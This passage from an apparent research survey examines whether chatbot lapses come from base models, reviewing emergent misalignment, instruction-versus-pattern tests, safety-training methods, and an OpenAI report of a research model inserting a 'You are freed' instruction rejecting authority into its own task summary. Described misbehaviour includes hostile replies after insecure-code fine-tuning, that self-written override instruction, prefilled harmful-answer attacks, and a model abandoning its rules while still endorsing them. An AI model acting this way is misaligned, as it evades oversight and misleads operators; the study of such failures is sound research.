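None of these prompts used a chat template, so the tuned models' greater scepticism also persists outside dialogues. But the study covers only small models and single-token answers, and most of its questions are about which sport an athlete plays. It also concerns facts, and the heads that affect whether a model relies on a claim or its memory may not be the ones that affect whether it follows an operator's instruction or a user's.

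### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

Reinforcement learning makes models solve more problems on the first attempt, and researchers disagree about why. It may elicit existing abilities, by making the model more likely to find solutions the base model already finds sometimes, or it may create new abilities. A common test is to give the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem and count how many problems each model solves at least once.

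In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran this test with Qwen3-4B on 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate on a single attempt from about 10% to 20%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so some of these successes may be lucky guesses.

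Zhang and colleagues also had the base model write the answers but used the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement on single attempts, which agrees with the token comparisons that support the reweighting view. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the improvement alone. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, cut its accuracy from 10% to 4.5%, so the improvement depended on both which tokens were used and where.

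A stronger form of the elicitation argument is that further training isn't needed. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reported that a better way of sampling from a base model could match reinforcement learning on single attempts. When Zhang and colleagues tried that method on AIME, it gave no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling. The two results come from different tests, but the second suggests that making the base model's most likely answers even more likely isn't always enough.

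On the other side, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates abilities by improving small steps that the model can then combine. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem about 12% of the time. The base model could in principle have produced the solution, but was unlikely to find it in any practical number of attempts. The dispute is therefore partly about whether making such a solution likely counts as creating a new ability.

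*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the results. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve within 128 attempts only when pre-training had included little of the task and the training problems were at the edge of the model's ability. Ordinary mathematics doesn't meet the first condition because base models have already seen a great deal of it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close the base model is to solving the task.

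New learning could account for more of post-training's effect in larger training runs. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a base model given 64 attempts solved all 29 problems that reinforcement learning appeared to have fixed. But when the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they regard as a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

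Minder and colleagues found no new features after an extended run of reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. That model could already reason before the run began, so the result doesn't show how much it differs from a base model overall. Marks and colleagues expect much larger runs to make models less like their base models, but published experiments are too small to show how much. The kind of task probably matters too, because a model would have more to learn from a long run on unfamiliar tools than from another run on school mathematics.

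### Which base behaviour remains within reach

Continuing a document is the easiest base-model behaviour to elicit, and text without a working chat template elicits it. If an airline's software dropped the template, its chatbot could produce a web page or a notebook file instead of a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5's response to the anthrax document suggests that some safety training would survive, but a rule about discussing only bookings may not. Post-training has taught the model to avoid anthrax recipes in general, whereas the booking rule exists only in the system prompt, and without the template nothing marks that text as the operator's.

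When the chat template is in place, its markers push the model towards an assistant's reply. Base behaviour should be easier to reach once the reply has begun, especially if the opening words lead away from what an assistant would say. Earlier comparisons of refusals found the same pattern, and the effect of "Alright" shows that a first word can also change how well a model reasons.

A long, fluent passage can bring back the base model's tendency to treat what it reads as true, even while the chatbot stays in character as the Assistant. The airline's bot may therefore be more likely to accept a false claim about the refund policy when a customer pastes in a detailed account than when they make the same claim in a sentence. Pandere and colleagues didn't test this in a dialogue, where the system prompt might contain the real policy.

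If a few choices account for most of the improvement in mathematical reasoning from post-training, one badly sampled choice could be enough to return a chatbot's performance towards the base model's level, even in an ordinary context. Several of the features that Minder and colleagues found only in the chat model respond to reasons for refusing. If one of them is active when a chatbot refuses a harmless request, the refusal more likely comes from post-training than from the base model.

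## How to tell whether an odd output comes from the base model

When an airline's chatbot answers a booking question with an opinion about a politician, a reader can't tell from the transcript whether the opinion came from the base model, post-training or a faulty server. Someone with access to both the chatbot and its base model can narrow down the cause with a few experiments, starting with the easiest.

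### Repeating the input

The simplest experiment is to send exactly the same input, including the system prompt, earlier turns and any account data, many times and count how often the odd output appears. An output with a 3% chance of appearing in any one run has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 99 runs. If the odd output doesn't appear in 300 runs, its true rate is probably below 1%.

The developer can then repeat the input at temperature zero, one request at a time and without reusing cached calculations, to rule out effects from random sampling and other users' requests. If the opinion still appears, it results from choosing the most likely token at each step. If it disappears, it was a less likely reply that sampling sometimes selected. Neither result explains why the model gave the opinion that probability.

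Counting how often an odd output appears can also reveal a fault in the service. Suppose 3% of replies begin with "He", but the same model on a separate, trusted machine gives that word a probability of 0.01%. The extra cases must then come from the serving software. A bug at Anthropic that sometimes dropped the most likely token could have caused this kind of discrepancy.

The chat template is the next thing to check. In the chat format OpenAI (2024) described, the application sets each message's role and the model generates the content, so the application can mislabel text even when the model works correctly. A developer should print the exact tokens that reached the model and compare them with the format used in training. If restoring a missing marker stops the lapse, the missing marker triggered it. The forum developer fixed the politics bot in roughly this way.

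Another test is to remove the chat template. Post-trained models write more like base models outside a dialogue, so an odd output that comes from the base model should become more common without the template. If it becomes rarer, it depends on the Assistant's format and more likely comes from post-training.

### Scoring the reply under both models

The last experiment compares probabilities. The developer gives the chatbot and its base model the same context, followed by a reply that someone has already written, and adds up the log-probability of each token:

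log p(reply | context) = Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | context, earlier tokens)

The developer does this for the odd reply and for a normal one, then calculates

shift = [log p_chat(odd) − log p_chat(normal)] − [log p_base(odd) − log p_base(normal)]

A negative shift means post-training made the odd reply less likely relative to the normal one, and a positive shift means it made the odd reply relatively more likely. The table gives invented values (natural logarithms) for the airline's chatbot and two base models it might have come from.

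| Model | Opinion | Refusal | Opinion minus refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot | −9.0 | −5.5 | −3.5 |
| Base model X | −14.0 | −15.5 | +1.5 |
| Base model Y | −21.4 | −14.5 | −6.9 |

If the chatbot came from base model X, the shift is −5.0. The base model's odds of giving an opinion were about 4.5 to 1, and post-training divided them by 148, so the lapse is a remnant of the base model's tendency. If the chatbot came from base model Y, the shift is +3.4. Post-training multiplied the odds of an opinion by about 30, so the developer should look for the cause in the example dialogues and rewards.

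The comparison has to include the refusal as well as the opinion. The chatbot gives the opinion a higher probability than either base model does, so someone who scored only the opinion would attribute it to post-training in both cases. This would be a mistake with base model X, because post-training raised the probability of the refusal far more than that of the opinion.

The two replies should be about the same length, since every extra token lowers the total score. An opinion can take thousands of forms, so it is safer to score several opinions and several refusals. A base model may have seen few chat markers, so its scores could partly reflect an unfamiliar format. Repeating the comparison with a plain transcript, labelled "Customer" and "Agent", would show how much the format matters.

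### Why a high base probability is not proof

A high probability under the base model is weak evidence that an odd output comes from it, because base models give high probabilities to most fluent text. Lin and colleagues found this even for an assistant's ordinary replies, so this test would make those replies look like reversion to base-model behaviour too.

Even a clearly negative shift doesn't prove that the lapse depended on the base model's tendency. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5's habit of answering "No" to simple sums could come from pre-training, post-training or both. If either source would have been enough on its own, comparing probabilities can't show which was responsible. A low base probability doesn't rule out the base model either, because reinforcement learning can amplify replies that the base model rarely produced.

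Repeating post-training without the suspected examples would give better evidence, as would a base model pre-trained without the suspected text. But pre-training a large model again costs far too much to justify for one odd reply.

An operator that rents a closed model can repeat inputs and usually lower the temperature, but scoring an output also requires the base model, which vendors seldom offer for their commercial chatbots. Giordani (2025) could score the same text under three models in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* because the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models are public. Marks and colleagues could compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model in the coin-toss experiment because they work at Anthropic. A customer who wanted to make the same comparison for Claude would have to rely on Anthropic.

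### Emergent misalignment as reversion

Giordani used this kind of scoring to study emergent misalignment, the hostile replies on unrelated subjects that a model can give after fine-tuning on insecure code. He compared Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, its instruction-tuned version, and a copy of the instruction-tuned version that was further trained on insecure code.

In his main example, a user asks the model to make a wish, and it replies that it wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The instruction-tuned model gave this reply less and less probability as the text became more unethical. The base model and the insecure-code model both gave it much more, and their curves looked alike. After the words "I wish I could", the instruction-tuned model favoured continuations such as "help", while the other two spread their probability more widely, over words including "control" and "erase". Giordani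 concludes that the insecure code weakened earlier alignment training and let the base model's behaviour return, much as elasticity predicts.

This example has no normal reply for comparison. Giordani's appendix partly makes up for this with average log-probabilities for 400 examples from each of nine datasets, some of which appear here.

| Text scored | Instruction-tuned | Base | Insecure-code |
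| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthful answers to general questions | −77 | −43 | −34 |
| Answers to everyday instructions | −124 | −95 | −82 |
| Compliant answers to harmful requests | −235 | −171 | −165 |
| Insecure code | −105 | −50 | −18 |

The instruction-tuned model also gave harmless text a low probability. Its log-probabilities were on average about 50% further below zero than the base model's on the four harmless datasets, and about 53% further on the five harmful ones. Giordani notes that the two kinds of text show no significant difference.

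The instruction-tuned model may have a narrow style and give a low probability to text in any other style. Its predictions were more concentrated than the base model's on all nine datasets, and the insecure-code model's fell in between. Further training could have moved the scores towards the base model's by broadening the style, without bringing back any particular tendency to do harm.

Two comparisons would help separate these explanations. One is to score a harmful answer and a refusal of the same request under all three models. Giordani had such pairs and used the refusals in another analysis, but reports no probabilities for them. The other is to score a model fine-tuned on secure code, which didn't become misaligned in the original experiments. If its scores moved just as far towards the base model's, that movement couldn't explain the misalignment.

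At each layer, Giordani also calculated the average difference between the instruction-tuned and base models' activations as they processed insecure code, and called this the alignment direction. He then measured how far along it each model's activations lay. The insecure-code model stayed close to the instruction-tuned one in the early layers and moved towards the base model from about layer 30.

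A model's position along one direction can't show that it has returned to its starting point. Suppose the base model is at (0, 0) on a map and the instruction-tuned model is at (10, 0). A model at (4, 20) is 60% of the way back to the base model along the first coordinate, but it is about twice as far from the base model as the instruction-tuned model is, because it has moved mostly along the second coordinate.

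One result from the original experiments is hard to explain as reversion to the base model. Fine-tuning on insecure code caused misalignment when the users in the training data had asked for ordinary code, but not when they had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. The assistant's replies were identical in both datasets. If fine-tuning only weakened the earlier alignment, both datasets should have caused misalignment.

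Giordani argues that the model learns from the intent behind the code. He found that the two versions produced different training signals, often pointing in opposite directions. Some of that opposition comes from his method, which first subtracts the overall average and so always puts the averages of two equally large groups on opposite sides of zero. The signals may still differ, but the explanation then depends on what sort of assistant would write such code, which is close to the persona view.

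### A different character or a damaged one

The persona view explains why the user's request made a difference, since someone who writes flawed code when asked for it isn't necessarily malicious. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o linked to morally questionable characters, which also suggests a change of character.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that the training also damages the model's ability to play characters at all. Costa and Vicente tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, each in its original form and after fine-tuning on secure or insecure code. Each version played 100 characters and answered 30 questions about morality ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5.

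Fine-tuning on insecure code pushed GPT-4o's answers to the extremes. The model chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. The answers also became less repeatable. Costa and Vicente define robustness as the inverse of the average spread between repeated answers by the same character to the same question. Robustness fell by an average of 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code, so the spread roughly quadrupled. It also fell by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, which suggests that a large part of the instability comes from fine-tuning of any kind.

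Answers varied more widely after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code. Among the questions with varying answers, about two thirds varied by a single point after secure code. After insecure code, between half and three quarters varied by two points or more, depending on the model. GPT-4o's highest and lowest answers to the same question, in the same character, were then at least four points apart in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with two after secure code and none before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can therefore directly cause a chatbot's answers to vary between runs, even at a temperature of 0.1.

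Costa and Vicente could examine activations only where the weights were public, and did so in Qwen3. They recorded one vector for each of 1,000 characters at every layer and calculated the participation ratio:

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. If the characters differ equally along ten directions, PR is 10, and if nearly all the variation lies along one, it is close to 1. The ratio was lower after insecure code than in the original model or after secure code, most clearly in the final layers. This comes from one training run per condition, so chance in training could explain some of it.

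A malicious character who sees everything in black and white might also give extreme answers, and if that character appeared in every role, the roles would also differ along fewer directions. Costa and Vicente accept that a change of character and a collapse can happen together. Their results don't test reversion, because the models they call "base" were chatbots that had already been through post-training. Giving the same questionnaire to Qwen's raw base models would help test it. If emergent misalignment is reversion, models fine-tuned on insecure code should give answers that resemble the raw base models' answers.

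Some of the controls count against a full return to the base model, since the chatbots could still follow simple instructions after training on insecure code. All four answered every question on a general-knowledge test with a single letter, as instructed, and none showed a statistically detectable drop in score. GPT-4o also made no errors in 300 attempts to look up numbers in a shuffled table.

### When a pattern contradicts an instruction

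Emergent misalignment requires further training, but a conversation can also make a chatbot depart from its instructions without changing its parameters. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) measures how easily this happens. A user tells the chatbot to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then insert several exchanges in which the assistant has answered "EU", and ask a new question, which the chatbot can answer by following either the instruction or the pattern.

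The tests covered 13 instruction-tuned models at temperature zero, with 1 to 50 inserted exchanges. Some instructions called for a fixed answer like "USA", and others required varied replies, such as translating each question into Russian when the earlier replies were in French. For some of the models, the table shows how often they followed the instruction, averaged over all conversation lengths, and the fewest inserted exchanges at which they followed it at most half the time.

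| Model | Fixed answers: followed | Switched at | Varied replies: followed | Switched at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

Every model failed to resist at least some of the instructions. Camassa and Shiller can't explain why the Llama models resist so well with fixed answers, since other models of similar size don't, and scores on a test of difficult science questions didn't predict resistance.

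The content of the instruction mattered a great deal for some models. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of fixed instructions that agreed with its training, such as to say "I love being helpful" or that the earth is round, but only 6% of instructions to say the opposite. Post-training evidently affects whether a model follows an instruction, and models stop following instructions sooner when those instructions go against their trained preferences.

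On average, models followed 43% of the instructions that required varied replies and 27% of those that required a fixed answer. Camassa and Shiller ran two more experiments on three of the models to find out why. In the first, the model had to classify each question as science or humanities, against a pattern of replying "economics". This task requires attention to the question but only a one-word answer, and the models did about as badly as with fixed answers. In the second, the model had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about an animal, against a pattern of sentences about geography. The models did at least as well on this task as with the other varied replies. The variety of the output, rather than engagement with the question, therefore seems to help a model follow its instruction despite the pattern.

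A simple copying mechanism would explain this. Some attention heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of whatever followed it. They have an exact token to copy after fifty identical answers, but not after fifty different paragraphs. This is harder to explain with the persona view, because an assistant who ignores its instructions in fifty varied replies is as clearly disobedient as one who writes "EU" fifty times. The persona view could still fit if, as Camassa and Shiller suggest may happen, natural prose keeps the model closer to its usual Assistant character, the region that Lu and colleagues mapped.

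Reasoning before answering helped both models tested with it. Hermes-4 70B rose from following 2% of instructions to 68% with fixed answers, and from 4% to 60% with varied replies. GPT-5.2 rose to 64% and 92%, from 57% with varied replies and from 10% or 17% with fixed answers (the paper gives both figures).

Hermes still failed in two ways, as the transcripts of its reasoning show. In one, it identified the mismatch between the Russian specified in the instruction and the French of the earlier replies, treated this as a user mistake, and answered in French. In the other, it concluded that every answer from then on should be "USA" and then wrote "EU". Better reasoning might prevent the first failure, but the reasoning in the second was already correct.

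Testing a chatbot is more reliable than asking it about its own behaviour. When Camassa and Shiller asked for a prediction before the final answer, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14% of trials and then followed it in 93%. Asking for a prediction can also change the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 41% of the fixed-answer instructions when it was not asked for a prediction and 14% when it was.

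Camassa and Shiller didn't test any raw base models, so their experiment can't show that post-trained models inherit the copying. Their closest test compared OLMo 3.1 32B at three stages of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model followed 4% of each kind of instruction. Preference training raised this to 11% for fixed answers and 22% for varied replies, and a final round of reinforcement learning added nothing. Post-training thus appears to add resistance to copying. This fits an inherited tendency to copy, but supervised fine-tuning could also have strengthened that tendency.

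*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) provides separate evidence that base models copy in this way. It tested OLMo 3 models during pre-training, using prompts that gave examples whose answers repeated or counted upwards, then asked a question whose correct answer broke the pattern. The 7-billion-parameter model strongly tended to continue the pattern, and its accuracy at counting letters stayed near zero throughout pre-training. The 32-billion-parameter model did the task more often, though its success could suddenly collapse.

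The "USA" and "EU" conversations would suit the scoring test because both replies are short and OLMo's weights are public. If the base model favoured "EU" even more strongly than the chatbot did after the same exchanges, the shift would be negative, and the case for an inherited tendency would be much stronger.

### An instruction in a task summary

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. One concerned an unreleased research model from the company's Astra family. When a long task fills a model's context, the model can summarise its progress and continue from the summary. While summarising a coding task, this model added an unrelated passage that began "You are freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots". The passage, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's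 *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit*, then rejected the authority of corporations and governments and promised to defend human culture and the natural world.

OpenAI found 27 summaries with unauthorised instructions. According to Outlook India's *You Are Freed*, the company called the behaviour extremely rare and warned that its examples don't show how often misalignment occurs. In one case, the model resumed its coding task without mentioning the instructions, and OpenAI observed no change in its behaviour. ABP Live's *OpenAI Model Goes Rogue, Tells Future Self To Ignore Humans And Rules* adds that the instructions did not appear in a later summary.

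These accounts don't establish where the passage came from. It reads like the prompts people post online to give a chatbot a rebellious personality, so the model could have learned the style in pre-training. It could also have met such prompts in post-training, for example in exercises on resisting them. Astera's Russian-language report, *Модель OpenAI сама добавляла инструкции об отказе от ограничений*, says that the cases came from a separate training run that OpenAI didn't use for the final model, and that the company later fixed a technical fault in how the summaries were produced. If that's right, the fault might explain why unrelated text entered a summary, but not why this particular text did.

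The model's later behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. If the model had switched to a character who rejects all authority, some sign of that character should have appeared in the rest of the task, especially with the instruction still in its context. A stray piece of familiar text therefore explains the coding case better, though coding may offer few chances for such a character to appear.

OpenAI could investigate further by searching both sets of training data for similar passages, regenerating the affected summaries many times, and scoring the passage and an ordinary summary under the research model and its base model. A high score from the base model would mean little by itself, since any model that has read many such prompts can probably continue one once it has begun. The more useful number would be the probability of the opening words, "You are freed", at the point where the summary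 of the coding work broke off.

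## Whether more or different training makes the assistant steadier

If some lapses begin with the base model, developers can try to improve that model. They can also change post-training, intervene while the model generates text, or protect the finished assistant's behaviour during later fine-tuning. Most experiments on these remedies measure refusals of harmful requests, which are easy to score. An airline that wants its chatbot to discuss only bookings needs to know which results also apply to that kind of rule.

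### Better examples in pre-training

On the persona view, a base model learns what AI assistants are like from what people have written about them, and much of that writing describes AIs that deceive or rebel. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on different text would produce a better assistant. The study compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One version was trained on ordinary text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic articles, papers and stories, which made up about 1% of the total and showed AIs behaving well for one version and badly for the other.

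The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the scenarios, so the other 1,503 are the fairer test. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Pre-training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
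| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by direct preference optimisation. Under a system prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action on 9% of the matched questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The gap between the two was 36 points before post-training and 25 points after. Because the prompts differed, this is only a rough measure of how much of the gap remained.

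After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Post-training therefore doesn't simply weaken a base model's tendencies. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may remove a bad behaviour more easily when the model has already learned to represent that behaviour.

Each full run took about 20,000 processor-hours on H100 graphics processors, and average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. A developer may not need to retrain from scratch, since adding the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training achieved most of the improvement. But each version was trained only once, the questions were multiple choice, and post-training included no reinforcement learning. The extra documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment.

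Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, obtained less encouraging results with models of up to 110 billion parameters. During midtraining, the stage between pre-training and post-training, they added documents about a fictional shipping dispatcher who either followed a charter of seven rules or maximised profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both aims led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the aims conflicted.

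The model trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In the reverse experiment, a model trained on text about profit chose profit 92% of the time, and the rate fell only to 46% when the same number of examples favoured the charter. Each model moved towards the aim in its newest examples, which looks like ordinary learning rather than a return to the base model.

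In conversation, the model that now preferred profit still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. An operator who checked a chatbot by asking about its rules would have missed the change.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. Their largest model followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on the charter. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% with charter training and 26% without it. When they replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in a model that answered without reasoning, the benefit of charter training shrank from 34 points to 8. A version that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose profit.

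These are rules rather than refusals, so they are closer to the airline's case. But the models learned them from training documents, and the fine-tuning examples contained no system prompts. A vendor can't add documents to pre-training for every customer's rules. It could add documents about AIs that follow whatever instructions their operators give, but neither study tried this.

### Training that reaches further into a reply

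Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried to extend the effect by changing the order of the training examples. They used direct preference optimisation on pairs of safe and unsafe replies, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

They first had the untrained model answer each prompt, then turned its answer and the two prepared replies into vectors that represent meaning. The difficulty of a pair depends on

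margin = cos(own answer, safe reply) − cos(own answer, unsafe reply)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is higher for vectors that point in more similar directions. A large margin means that the model already tends towards the safe reply, so the pair is easy. Training runs through three stages, from the easiest third of the pairs to the hardest. Within a stage, the share of pairs available at step t of T is

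c(t) = √((1 − c₀²) · t/T + c₀²)

where c₀ sets the share available at the start. If c₀ is small, about 71% of the stage's pairs are available at the halfway point, so the hardest ones enter slowly. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference, so the penalty no longer pulls it back to where it began.

To see how far into a reply the effect reached, Kumar and colleagues measured how much training reduced the log-probability of each token in 200 unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, standard training reduced it by an average of 3.3 and the staged curriculum by 9.0, equivalent to dividing the probability by about 27 and about 8,100. These are averages, so some tokens may have changed much less.

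Across three models and three safety tests, the rate of harmful replies fell from 23.5% with standard training to 9.9%. When an attacker supplied the start of a harmful answer, Qwen3-8B continued it 23.5% of the time, down from 60%. Scores on two tests of general ability changed by at most about 3 points, and the models hardly ever refused harmless requests.

Introducing harder pairs gradually seems to matter more than using new reference models. An earlier method with three stages and new reference models, but with pairs in random order within each stage, averaged about 19% harmful replies. The gradual schedule alone, with a fixed reference model, averaged about 14%.

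All these models started with their original safety training deliberately removed. The ordinary releases already gave few harmful replies, so there was little left to improve. Kumar and colleagues expect the curriculum to work for goals other than safety but didn't test any. An airline could write pairs of replies, one that keeps its bookings rule and one that breaks it, but the rule would then be part of the model's training and harder to change than a line in a system prompt.

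### Reopening the assistant's turn

If a model makes its safest decisions at the start of a reply, software could recreate that starting point partway through. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) does this by inserting the assistant header, the chat-template markers that open the assistant's turn. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation, adds the header and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original reply and shows the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original reply continues.

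In a second version, a simple classifier uses the model's activations at the inserted header to predict whether the reply so far is harmful, so the model doesn't have to write anything extra. These classifiers were more than 99.5% accurate on validation data. Classifiers that used the last ordinary token of the reply did consistently worse, which fits Minder and colleagues' finding that many of the features added by post-training act at template markers.

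Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B by supplying the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The unmodified model refused to continue at most 1.3% of the time on any of four sets of requests. A version that other researchers had fine-tuned to refuse partway through a reply did so 47% to 61% of the time. Inserting the header raised the rate to between 79% and 94%, and the classifier raised it to nearly 100%. The written version also worked on Claude Sonnet 4. Without it, the model refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. With it, the rate was more than 95%, even after 500 tokens.

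The written version wrongly flagged 6.2% of harmless requests that contain alarming words, and the classifier flagged 0.4%. Each classifier check takes about 25 milliseconds, but some harmful text can reach the user between checks. Like activation capping, the classifier needs access to the model's activations. A customer of a closed model could therefore use only the written version, and only if the vendor allowed the software to insert the header.

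All of this depends on the model learning to recognise harmful content in post-training. A remark about a politician isn't harmful, so the existing classifier probably wouldn't stop it. An operator could train another classifier on replies that keep or break its own rule, but Zhang and colleagues used about 30,000 conversations to train theirs. The written version might work without another classifier, because a model that starts a new turn with the system prompt still in its context might reply that it can only help with bookings. This would be fairly easy to test.

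### Protecting the assistant from later fine-tuning

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, try to preserve the vendor's safety training during an operator's fine-tuning by protecting a small set of tokens. They had the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B answer harmful questions, then compared its token probabilities with the base model's at every position. They chose the 50 tokens in the vocabulary whose probability in the chat version exceeded that in the base model by the most on average. The top ten include "cannot" and "assistant", but also "I", "or" and a comma.

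In one test, Wang and colleagues added 5 to the scores of these 50 tokens at every step, which multiplies their odds against any other token by about 148. The rate of harmful replies fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. Banning the tokens raised it to 41.5%. When they boosted random tokens instead, the rate was 35%.

During fine-tuning, the method adds a KL penalty that keeps the model's probabilities for these tokens close to those of a frozen copy of the original assistant. It also uses the frozen copy's predictions from the assistant header and the reply so far, without the user's request, so that a harmful request has less influence on them.

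Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to classify news stories, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful replies on HarmBench, a safety test, from 7% to 95%, while the new method raised it to only 13.5%. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the new method lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 89.1% on the news task and from 95.9% to 92.8% on a film-review task.

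The 50 tokens account for less of this success than the title suggests. The harmful rate was 73% with a penalty on the whole vocabulary. Restricting the penalty to the chosen tokens reduced it to 69%, and giving more weight to the most important ones reduced it to 51.5%. Adding the predictions made without the user's request cut it to 10.5%. A final adjustment, meant to balance safety against accuracy, raised it to 13.5%.

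An operator with clean data might gain very little from the method. When the news data contained no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning left the harmful rate at 8%. The method reduced it to 6% but lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 88.6%. The protected tokens come from refusals of harmful requests, and words such as "cannot" may have little to do with whether a chatbot stays on the subject of bookings.

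In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead leave out the examples most likely to do damage. They calculate the size of each example's gradient, which measures how strongly training on that example would change the model's parameters. They first set aside examples with unusually high or low loss, then train on the remaining examples whose gradients are closest to the median size, usually 20% of each batch.

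Building on the idea of elasticity, Bach and colleagues expected that examples with large gradients would contradict what post-training had taught, and so would pull the assistant back towards its base model. To test this, they fine-tuned two assistants on different selections from 15,000 harmless instructions and measured the KL divergence between each resulting model and two earlier models.

| Model | Examples used | Distance from base model | Distance from original assistant |
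| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Middling gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Middling gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

This is better evidence for elasticity than Ji and colleagues' rebound experiment because the new data were harmless. In both cases, training on the examples with large gradients left the model closer to its base version. But Llama remained much closer to the original assistant than to the base model, so it returned at most partway.

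The examples with large gradients were often questions with very short answers, whereas the assistants tended to write long ones. Some of the movement may therefore have been a change in style. The method could also discard the examples an operator needs when fine-tuning a model to give shorter replies.

Bach and colleagues then trained models on four tasks in succession and averaged the success rate of harmful requests over the four stages. For Qwen2.5, the average was 36.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, 31.1% with randomly selected examples and 10.2% with their method. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 44.2%, 31.9% and 18.3%, with a standard deviation of about 17 points even for the last. Models trained with their method performed the tasks about as well as those given ordinary fine-tuning, or better, but the method needed 51% more computation. The safety results again concern refusals, except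 for a test of truthfulness, on which the method also did better than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Whether larger models are steadier

Operators might hope to avoid all this by waiting for larger models. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested five Qwen3.5 chatbots of different sizes on ordinary instructions. They asked each model to do a familiar task normally, then to depart from it by choosing a wrong option, giving the opposite of a text's sentiment or doubling the answer to a sum. They counted failures only on questions the model had answered correctly the first time:

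failure rate = P(usual answer when told to depart from it | correct answer when asked normally)

This keeps a model from appearing to follow instructions merely because it can't do the task. The table gives the failure rates on four of the nine datasets, averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

| Parameters | Reading questions | Film reviews | Financial news | MultiArith sums |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
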